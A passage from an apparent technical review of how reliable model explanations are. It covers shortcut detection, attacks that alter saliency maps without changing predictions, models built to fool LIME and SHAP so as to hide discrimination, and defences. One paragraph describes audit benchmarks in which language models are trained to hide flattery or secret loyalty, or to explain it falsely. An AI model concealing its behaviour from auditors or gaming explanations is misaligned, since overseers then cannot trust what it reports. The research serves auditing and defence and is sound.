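For the dogs, the maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model did not rely on it as when it did. This agrees with the 2026 watermark study, which used different networks and measures. None of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blurred background.

A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the two kinds of model on such images and concluded that the maps gave no warning. But for the hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak by the researchers' own standard, so the maps did differ. To tell whether that difference could serve as a warning, we would need to know whether it is larger than the difference between maps from two normal models trained separately.

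Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also object that such figures are hard to interpret. In their simulation, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure of how well a method detects a known shortcut. They instead train a classifier to predict from an explanation whether the model has a shortcut. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without, trained the classifier on the maps from 70 models in each group, and tested it on the maps from the other 30 in each group. An accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier found no usable information in the maps.

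When the shortcut was a small square in the corner of pictures of simple 3D objects, the classifier was 100% accurate with integrated gradients. It was right even for images that lacked the square and came from classes that never had it in training, although the maps for these images showed no obvious sign that a person could use. On a dataset of simpler 2D shapes, its accuracy was 80% overall and 59% for images of this kind.

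Maps can therefore contain information about a shortcut even when people can't see that information. But the classifier was trained on 140 models whose status was known, and the shortcut was the same in training and testing. A developer who could build such a collection would already suspect the shortcut. The result justifies looking for a better way to read the maps, but doesn't yet provide one.

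Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people in 2022, and warned one group about possible shortcuts. Participants who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5, with or without the warning. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3. The median fell to 2 only for those who were warned and used TCAV, which tests how strongly the output depends on a concept the user specifies. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms about the tag, but the user has to think of the concept first.

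Generating the list of candidate features automatically can reduce the need to suspect a particular feature in advance. *SPELUNKA* (2026) does this for vision-language models, which relate images to text. One model writes a caption for each image, and another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings from the caption. The procedure merges synonyms, then looks for spurious correlations between these items and the tested model's response to a query. It uses no saliency map, and it can find only features described in the captions, so it may miss a faint patch of noise.

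### Planted features in newer models

Most of the results so far are from 2020 to 2023 and concern networks that are small by today's standards. Few tests cover newer image models. *HiLRP* (2026) describes the datasets with known answers as narrow and built mainly for convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained networks, including vision transformers, but it scores attribution maps against the outline of the object, so a map that highlights the background scores badly even if the network really uses the background.

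Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, planted features to test the measures of faithfulness themselves. They placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same range of backgrounds for every class. Four networks, including one transformer, classified the images with about 99% accuracy, which shows that the networks used the shapes. The researchers then checked how closely each measure tracked the overlap between a map and the shape.

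Average Drop, a common measure, did worst. It multiplies the image by the map and records how much the network's confidence falls. A map that highlights everything leaves the image intact and gets a perfect score. On ordinary photographs, a map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere scored about as well as maps from real explanation methods. A measure called ROAD did not have this flaw. It compares the effect of removing the highest-ranked pixels with that of removing the lowest-ranked ones, and fills in the removed pixels to blend with their surroundings.

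For language models, tests with planted features began with single words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) inserts words that determine the label into some of the training texts, then trains one model on the original data and another on a mix of original and altered texts. Accuracy on texts that all contain the shortcut shows whether the second model learned it. If it did, a good explanation method should rank the inserted words first. Sarpong and Commey point out that human annotations can't provide this kind of ground truth.

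In newer tests, researchers train whole behaviours into models. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send the model prompts and read its answers.

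This comparison depends on how much a model reveals about its behaviour when questioned. *Pando* (2026) controls for that by training models to explain their planted behaviour truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any method that examined its internals. When they were false or missing, which is when an auditor most needs other evidence, gradient-based attribution did better than the other internal methods.

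False alarms occur here too. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained small add-ons that make a model describe its own hidden behaviour. Their method detected all seven behaviours they planted. An earlier method of the same kind missed some of them and consistently reported behaviours the model didn't have instead. An auditor who didn't know which behaviours had been planted would have received an explanation that was specific and consistent but wrong.

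*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that researchers plant such behaviours with narrow extra training, and that a tool that finds them may miss behaviours that arise naturally. Results from AuditBench support this concern. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, so even among planted behaviours, a tool's success depends on how researchers planted them.

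## How small changes to an input change its explanation

An explanation can change drastically when the input hardly changes and the model's output stays the same, which tests with planted features don't check for. The cause is sometimes ordinary noise or image compression, and sometimes a change designed to mislead. This can happen even with a function of two variables.

### One output, two explanations

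The function g(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) is a small neural network, because it equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). ReLU, which many image networks use in their neurons, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are almost the same, and g returns 1.00 for both.

| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
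| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Shapley values, unknown features set to zero | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The gradient flips because the line x₁ = x₂ divides the plane into two flat pieces with different slopes. Sarpong and Commey describe the general pattern for ReLU networks, whose output is continuous and piecewise linear but whose gradient is piecewise constant, so it jumps wherever two pieces meet. A network that classifies photographs has an enormous number of pieces, and most images probably lie close to a boundary.

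Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs. Here φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.99)] = 0.505, and none of the outputs in the formula changes by more than 0.01 when the inputs change by 0.01. In general, if the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, a change of size ε moves each Shapley value by at most 2Lε. This bound still allows large changes in a steep network, where L is large. An attacker can change the Shapley values while keeping the output for the full image constant, because the formula also uses the outputs for partly blanked copies. Even in the small example, the ranking flips under all three methods, so anyone who sees only the top feature gets opposite answers before and after the change.

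Integrated gradients flip here because the baseline (0, 0) lies on the line x₁ = x₂, so the whole path from the baseline to the input runs along one side of the kink. With the baseline (0, 0.5), the scores change only from (0.02, 0.48) to (0, 0.50), because at most the last 2% of the path lies beyond the kink. Averaging along a path therefore removes many, but not all, of the gradient's jumps.

### From disturbed maps to chosen maps

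Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such changes in photographs. For an image x with the explanation I(x), they looked for a change δ that would

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel and the same predicted class

where D measures how much the two explanations differ. One version of D measured how far the scores of the top pixels fell, and another how far the map's centre of mass moved. The search took 300 small steps, each in the direction that increased D.

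The test used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network had classified correctly. It covered the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of relevance propagation that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. For comparison, a second test randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. These random changes alone left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after, although the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. The optimised changes altered the maps far more, and the maps from integrated gradients changed least.

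Ghorbani and colleagues found the same weakness in influence functions, which explain an output by the training examples that affected it most. After they altered a picture of a flower, on average only two of its five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

A third version of their attack raised the scores in a region chosen beforehand. In one example, the map for a truck moved to a cloud above it. Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the whole map match a chosen target hᵗ. They minimised

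‖h(x + δ) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation and g is the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the output constant, and γ sets the balance between them. Minimising the first term by small steps requires the network's second derivative, which is zero for a ReLU network wherever it exists. So they replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, and then tested the finished images on the original network.

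They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, relevance propagation and PatternAttribution. In each run they drew two ImageNet photographs at random and altered one so that its map would match the other's. The network, VGG-16, gave the altered image the same classification every time, and its output typically changed by only about 0.001. The new maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods, and three other network designs gave comparable results. Guided backpropagation's maps barely change when a network's weights are random, so a method can be insensitive to what the network has learned and still be easy to manipulate through the input.

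These changes can be invisible partly because images have so many pixels. For a single neuron, g(x) = q(wᵀx), Ghorbani and colleagues show that a small change δ to the input changes every entry of the gradient by the proportion wᵀδ · q″/q′. If δ moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, wᵀδ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of Euclidean length 1 with 50,000 equal entries, that is about 224ε, so tiny changes to single pixels add up. Their attacks also had less effect on smaller images.

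The single neuron is a limited example because its gradient is always a multiple of w, so δ makes the whole map brighter or dimmer without changing which pixels stand out. The same δ also changes the output. For the map to highlight different pixels while the output stays constant, a network must have pieces that slope in different directions, as the max function does. In larger networks, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the map fastest can be nearly perpendicular to the one that changes the output fastest.

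### Is the model fragile, or the explanation?

One reply, which Ghorbani and colleagues make about their own results, is that the explanations before and after the attack are both correct. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one particular input, and that sensitivity differs between the original input and the altered one.

In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations that change in this way are not faithful. They assume, following Jacovi and Goldberg, that a model reasons in the same way when it gives the same output for similar inputs. The max function is a counterexample. When x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, a small change can switch which one the function returns while barely changing the output. The gradient correctly reflects this switch, so instability alone doesn't prove that a map is wrong.

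This sensitivity limits what a person can do with the gradient map. Suppose a doctor uses the highlighted region to decide where to take a biopsy, but the map for an indistinguishable image with the same diagnosis would highlight a different region. The gradient correctly identifies which pixels would change the output if altered slightly. But the doctor wants to know what in the tissue led to the diagnosis, and the answer shouldn't depend on differences too small to see.

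### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the fragility of explanations geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who keeps the output constant moves along this surface, and the gradient turns as the surface bends. On a circle of radius r, moving a distance s turns the perpendicular by an angle of s/r, where 1/r is the curvature.

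Their theorem extends this to networks. Let n(x) be the gradient rescaled to length 1, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. For two inputs p and p₀ on the same surface,

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

where λ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, d is the length of the shortest route along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem covers networks in which a smooth function, softplus, takes the place of ReLU:

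softplus(t) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βt))

Softplus gets closer to ReLU as β increases. The theorem also assumes that the gradient's length stays above some positive minimum. It allows the explanation to change a lot if the surface bends sharply or if two inputs that look alike are far apart along the surface.

For the max function, the surface of inputs with output 1 is a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The curvature there is infinite, and the gradient turns by 90 degrees over a walk of 0.02. Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds off the corner:

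g_β(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + (1/β) log(1 + e^(β(x₁ − x₂)))

Its gradient is (s, 1 − s), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂))). The strongest curvature is now β/√2. The two inputs are about 0.014 apart along the surface, so the rescaled gradient can change by at most about 0.01β between them. The table gives the gradient before rescaling.

| β | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Gradient at (1, 0) | Output at (1.00, 0.99) |
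|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.73, 0.27) | 1.69 |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.06 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 |
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.00 |

A β of 10 works well here. The scores hardly change when the two features are nearly tied, and x₁ gets all the credit when it is clearly larger. With β = 1 the scores are even more stable, but at (1, 0) x₂ gets 27% of the credit, although the real function doesn't depend on x₂ there until x₂ exceeds 1. This happens because the gradient explains the smoothed function, which differs from the real one, as the last column shows.

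Dombrowski and colleagues use the smoothed network only to compute explanations and keep the original for predictions. In their experiments, values of β around 1 worked well. Lowering β on manipulated images restored maps close to the originals for every method they considered. When they attacked the smoothed maps directly, the attack still had some effect, but the maps resembled the target much less than before, and the changes to the images were equally or slightly more visible.

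SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as much computation. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent for a one-layer network if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution. With the max function, for example, noise pushes some of SmoothGrad's copies of the input across the kink, so their average gradient mixes (1, 0) with (0, 1).

The theorem explains why smoothing should help, but it doesn't guarantee much about a given map. C comes from multiplying the sizes of the weights across all layers, and for a deep network the bound may be far too large to rule anything out. The practical evidence for smoothing comes from the experiments.

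### Training models to resist small changes

If the fragility lies in the model, another option is to change the model. In adversarial training, each training step first finds the small change to an image that increases the model's error the most, and then trains the model on the altered image. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied what this does to explanations. They start with a bound for a single layer, f(x) = H(wᵀx):

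‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

Low curvature and small weights therefore make the gradient stable. But as with the single neuron above, this gradient is always a multiple of w, so the bound covers only the map's strength, not which pixels stand out, and is less informative than the experiments.

The researchers compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that blurs the network's internal activations. After adversarial training, the maps changed less when they added random noise to the images, and with the blur they changed less still. But another measure of instability, the relative change in the map divided by the change in the output, got worse. The table gives this measure for gradient maps (lower is better) and each network's accuracy on normal images.

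| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Adversarial | With blur | Instability: ordinary | Adversarial | With blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

In these figures, the blur recovers only some of the stability lost to adversarial training, although Bhusal and colleagues write that it restores stability. All three networks remain less stable than after ordinary training. The measure is also hard to interpret here because it divides the change in the map by the change in the output. Adversarial training is meant to make the output change less, which can raise the result even if the map changes no more than before. The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret. It ranges from about 10 to 30 percentage points, which few hospitals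 would accept in exchange for a more stable map.

Maps from adversarially trained networks also look cleaner, with a few strong pixels instead of scattered noise. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical explanation. If every pixel may change by at most ε, the largest possible change in the output is approximately

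ε · Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Training against the worst change therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients. The same kind of penalty on a linear model's weights makes the model drop features, so we expect many gradients to be close to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks and a variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks, the trained network approaches a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among the most accurate classifiers, minimises the average of the sum of the absolute gradients plus a measure of complexity.

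Their experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fit the theory. When they limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the maps did not become sparser. How clean the maps look therefore depends on which attacks the developer trained against. A cleaner map reflects a real difference in the network, but it isn't evidence that the remaining pixels are the ones that matter for the target.

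### Newer models and other kinds of data

The early attacks needed the model's internals and hundreds of steps. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, use a single step and need only the model's predictions and explanations. To attack a picture of a dog, they proceed as follows:

1. Find the class the model considers second most likely, such as "cat".
2. Take the image that the model most confidently assigns to that class, and compute its explanation.
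3. Select the pixel values with the highest positive scores.
4. Blend those values faintly into the dog picture, at the same positions.

The figures below show the total change in the map as a percentage of the original map's total, for both the attack and plain random noise. They are for a blending weight of 3% and DeepLIFT SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values.

| Network | Share of positive values blended in | Change from attack | Change from noise |
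|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Vision transformer | 1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| Vision transformer | 10% | 71.9% | 31.5% |

In all four cases, the model's confidence changed by about one percentage point or less. The attack is clearly more effective than noise on the transformer but hardly more effective on ResNet-18, where ordinary noise could cause most of the change in the explanation. Pesce and colleagues stress that the attack requires little access to the model. This matters for outsiders who can only submit images, since a developer who wants to mislead can change the model itself.

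*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* extends the question to CLIP, a family of vision-language models. Babadi and Karimipour (2026) explain CLIP's outputs with a map of how similar each patch of the image is to a word. Their attack makes patches more similar to a different word without changing the prediction. In one example, the model still recognised a bench, but the map's emphasis shifted towards the background.

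Babadi and Karimipour measured the overlap between the top patches before and after the attack, dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. Depending on the version of CLIP, the overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. An overlap of 0.45 means that roughly 62% of the top patches stayed the same, and 0.87 means about 93%. Predicted probabilities changed by at most 0.004 on average. Babadi and Karimipour conclude that the maps can be "arbitrarily manipulated", but these figures don't support that, least of all on Flickr30k. They also call one term of their objective the main driver of the shift, but in their own comparison the attack changed the map most when that term was removed, with an overlap of 0.72 compared with 0.79 for the full attack.

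The CLIP map isn't a gradient, so kinks in the model's output can't fully explain why it changes. CLIP's prediction comes from a single vector for the whole image, while the map uses separate vectors for the patches. An attacker can change the patch vectors while barely changing the image vector. This suggests that the map was only loosely related to the prediction even before the attack, which is a more serious fault than instability.

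Attacks on text have to replace whole words, so a reader may notice them. Ivankay and colleagues first find the words whose removal changes the explanation most. They try up to 15 near-synonyms for each and keep the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted class. Across five datasets and six types of network, this worked much better than random synonyms. In a film review, they changed "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage". The correlation between the old and new word scores was below 0.2, while the model's confidence stayed at 99%. But in a news story, their attack replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", a different person, so even a faithful explanation might well change.

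Measures of stability can also exaggerate how much an explanation has changed. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) gives an example with LIME-type explanations for a text about headaches. Originally, "headaches" had a weight of 2.80 and the next word had 0.30. As the attack went on, different words filled the lower ranks and the text's wording got worse ("tried" became "strived"), but "headaches" stayed first, with a weight between 2.85 and 3.06. A measure that treats every rank equally would show a large change, even though the explanation's main message was intact. Researchers who reword texts to test explanations of a language model's internal features also need to separate real changes from trivial ones.

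*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proposes a defence for text classifiers that combine predictions from many random subsets of the words. It gives a mathematical guarantee, at 99% confidence, that the explanation will include a certain share of the words an attacker altered. The guaranteed share rises as the explanation reports more words and falls as the attacker changes more words. By default the method draws 10,000 subsets, each leaving out 80% of the words, so it suits only classifiers that still work on the remaining 20%.

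Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared ten explanation methods on eight networks and three medical image datasets in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They tested three kinds of naturally occurring damage to the images, and an attack that could change each pixel by at most 2 on the scale of 0 to 255. The table shows how similar the explanation maps for skin lesions were before and after the images were changed, where 1 means identical. AttnLRP is a version of relevance propagation for transformers, and LibraGrad is a gradient method adapted to transformers.

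| Method and network | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GradCAM++, ResNet-50 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| AttnLRP, vision transformer | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| LibraGrad, vision transformer | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Under attack, the plain gradient scored 0.29 on ResNet-50. Repetto and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most robust method for convolutional networks, but its scores are oddly constant. SmoothGrad draws new random noise each time it runs, so two maps of the same unaltered image would also differ, and much of the gap between 0.62 and 1 may come from that. GradCAM++ handles lower contrast well but the attack badly, so a hospital worried about old scanners might choose a different method from one worried about fraud. Compression and speckle noise also lowered ResNet-50's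 accuracy from 91% to 77% and 73%, respectively. When the prediction changes, the explanation should change too, so the contrast test is the fairest of the three.

### Stable but wrong

An explanation method can be stable without being informative. A method that highlights the centre of every image is perfectly stable. The gradient of any linear model is too, because it is the same for every input, yet in the simplest suppressor problem it highlights the uninformative feature. An abrupt change in an explanation also doesn't make it wrong, since the gradient of the max function jumps at the kink but is correct on both sides of it.

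Smoothing can also make a map more stable by making it less specific to the model. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that as they lowered β, the gradient maps looked more like those of guided backpropagation and relevance propagation. Guided backpropagation fails the random-weights test, so this resemblance is a reason to repeat the test on smoothed maps before trusting them.

People seem to prefer the cleaner maps regardless. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience, who rated from 1 to 5 how much each map made them trust the model's classification. The average rating was 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training, and 3.14 for adversarial training with the added blur. On the two datasets the images came from, the clothing dataset and CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate than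 the networks the students trusted more.

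## Why a model's behaviour on real data does not settle its explanation

Two models can give the same output for every input that ever occurs and still have different explanations. This happens because most explanation methods also depend on how a model responds to off-distribution inputs, which are unlike any in real data. Training and testing don't check those responses, so they may be accidental, and a dishonest developer can choose them.

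### Two thermometers

Suppose that a model reads two thermometers, x₁ and x₂, in the same tank, and that the two always agree. The models

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

fₖ(x₁, x₂) = (1 − k)x₁ + kx₂

then give the same output for every real input, whatever the number k. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (1 − k, k). With k = 1, the second model ignores the first thermometer and uses only the second. With k = 1,000, its gradient is (−999, 1,000), and a reader would think that the model is extremely sensitive to both.

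In ordinary training, k depends on the random starting weights. Each step of plain gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its feature. The two features are equal, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them does not change. For example, a model that starts with the weights (0.9, −0.5) and learns the data perfectly ends with (1.2, −0.2), which sum to 1 and still differ by 1.4.

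The value of k matters once the thermometers disagree. If the first thermometer breaks, f fails, the model with k = 1 works as before, and the model with k = 1,000 gives absurd answers. No test on past data could have shown which of these models a company had.

### How much the data leave open

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume that real data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs, as the thermometer readings lie on the line x₁ = x₂. Researchers call this surface the data manifold, and many expect real images to lie close to one. The theorem is that any smooth function on the surface can be extended to the whole space, and we can freely choose the extension's derivatives perpendicular to the surface. The original function fixes only the derivatives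 along the surface, because these describe how the output changes from one real input to the next.

If the surface has d dimensions and the input has D features, the data therefore constrain only d of the D directions. A second theorem applies this to the gradient, gradient times input and one version of relevance propagation. It states that for any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier that agrees with the first on all real data and whose explanation differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D.

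This bound is weaker than it seems because it assumes that no score is larger than 0.5, so a target that highlights 5% of the pixels at full strength differs from a blank map by only 0.0125. If d/D were 0.02, the theorem would not rule out a blank map. The experiments are more convincing. Anders and colleagues trained networks on three image datasets to produce maps in the shape of the number 42. On test images, the maps' similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all gave manipulated maps for the same network.

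They also imagine a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on sex and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds taxes, which are always 40% of income, as a feature. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing any decision. If the multiple is large, the weights on income and taxes are far larger than the weight on sex, and the explanation makes the decision look purely financial.

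### Explanations that query unrealistic inputs

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of the input instead of relying on derivatives. In the thermometer example, copies that change x₁ and x₂ separately reveal k, so if both readings average 0, LIME and interventional SHAP return (1 − k, k) at the input (1, 1), as the gradient does. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Mixing values from different people produces children with licences, and the explanation then depends partly on what the model predicts for them. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model can match the true function on all real data and still have drastically different Shapley values.

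In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that a model can hide discrimination this way. They used records of 6,172 Florida defendants with risk scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, as well as data on 1,994 US communities and 1,000 loan applicants. For each dataset, they began with a model that decided by race or sex alone. They then built versions that made the same decisions on inputs that looked real but used one or two innocuous features on inputs that looked synthetic. These versions could separate the two kinds of input because the altered copies that LIME and SHAP generate, especially LIME's, are easy to tell from real records.

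The table shows how often race or sex stopped being the top-ranked feature in the explanation, and how often the altered model made the same prediction as the original on real test cases.

| Dataset | LIME, one innocuous feature | SHAP, one | SHAP, two | Agreement, LIME version | Agreement, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 75% |
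| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 100% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool when the model used two innocuous features in combination. Slack and colleagues explain that SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP spreads the credit over several, and race is more often still ranked first. SHAP's altered copies are also harder to recognise because they combine values from real records.

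The SHAP results are weaker than they look in the first columns, because the altered models did not fully keep the original behaviour. On the communities data, their decisions differed from the original's on a quarter of real cases, so race did have less influence on them. The LIME results don't have this problem. Models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, so an auditor who ran both would have noticed a conflict.

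These experiments show that an innocuous explanation is not evidence of a fair model, but they don't show that companies use such explanations to hide discrimination. The discrimination also wasn't hard to find by other means. The original COMPAS model gave every African American defendant one result and everyone else the other, so anyone who compared its decisions on real defendants would have seen this at once.

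### Networks trained to give misleading activation maps

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained image classifiers so that GradCAM would highlight the borders of the image instead of its content. On the task of detecting fake or altered irises in eye scans, the classifiers with misleading maps scored 0.977, compared with 0.972 for classifiers trained to attend to regions that people had marked as important.

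Part of the reason lies in how a classifier turns its class scores into probabilities. With two classes and scores y₁ and y₂, the probability of the first is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(y₁ − y₂)))

which depends only on the difference. Adding the same quantity to both scores changes no probability, even if that quantity varies from image to image. But GradCAM uses the gradient of one score, so its map can change. Two networks can therefore give the same probabilities for all inputs, real or not, and still have different GradCAM maps.

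Piland and colleagues propose explaining the class's score minus the average score of the other classes, so that any amount added equally to all the scores cancels out. They tested this on four networks that classify ImageNet photographs by measuring how much each kind of map changed after the misleading training. The figures are mean squared differences, so lower is better. GradCAM++ is a variant of GradCAM that uses higher-order derivatives.

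| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| GradCAM on score differences | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| GradCAM++ on score differences | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

Using differences clearly helped GradCAM on three of the networks, but not on ConvNeXt, and had little effect on GradCAM++. In their abstract, Piland and colleagues call the new maps "not susceptible" to this kind of training, but their table shows only that the maps are usually less susceptible. They also do not report trying to train a network against the new maps. The theorem by Anders and colleagues gives a reason to expect that this could succeed, because real data determine a difference between two scores, like a single score, only along the surface.

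### Projecting explanations and checking queries

As a defence, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface, because the model's behaviour on real data determines that part. In the thermometer example, projecting (1 − k, k) onto the line x₁ = x₂ gives (½, ½) for every k. In the bank example, the projected gradient is about 0.90 for sex, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, with or without the manipulation. On images, the projected maps were also much more robust when the researchers trained networks specifically to manipulate them.

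Applying this requires an estimate of the surface. For simple images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they had to train another network, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The result also depends on the units. If the second thermometer used a scale with x₂ = 10x₁, the projected gradient of f = x₁ would be about (0.01, 0.10), which gives the larger value to the thermometer that the model ignores.

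Another defence is to check whether the model's outputs are anomalous given the inputs the explanation method queries. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) uses this check both to detect an attack and to correct the explanation. The defence reduced the effect of Slack and colleagues' attack on several datasets, and SHAP was easier to defend than LIME. With k = 1,000, such a check has a good chance of working, because readings of 1.01 and 1.00 produce an output of about −9. It can't help with k = 1, because using the second thermometer instead of the first produces normal-looking outputs everywhere.

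Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results and tried multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They report that the product resisted the attack better than either method alone, but they did not test it against a model built to mislead the product. I doubt it would resist such a model, because the product is zero whenever either score is. In one example from Slack and colleagues, the attack changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0. The product would then be 0 even if SHAP alone had exposed the model.

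### The price of conditional Shapley values

In principle, observational Shapley values (often called conditional) depend only on the model's behaviour on realistic inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) recommend them in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, partly because interventional (or marginal) Shapley values can hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes.

The price is that a feature the model ignores can get credit, as body mass index did in the mortality model. Janzing and colleagues work through the case f = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is ½. For the input (1, 1), knowing either feature reveals the other, so

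v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1, 2}) = 1

Whichever feature comes first in the ordering gets the whole difference of ½, and the second gets nothing. Averaged over both orderings, each feature gets ¼, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. The marginal version gives ½ to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

The ignored feature gets less credit as its correlation with the used feature falls. If the two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, then for the model f = x₁ at the input (1, 1), Rozenfeld's formula gives x₁ a score of 1 − ρ/2 and x₂ a score of ρ/2. The ignored feature x₂ therefore still gets a quarter of the credit at ρ = 0.5. Exact copies also lower the score of the feature that the model uses. With ten identical features, each gets a tenth of the credit, so a company could make a sensitive feature look unimportant by adding others that carry the same information.

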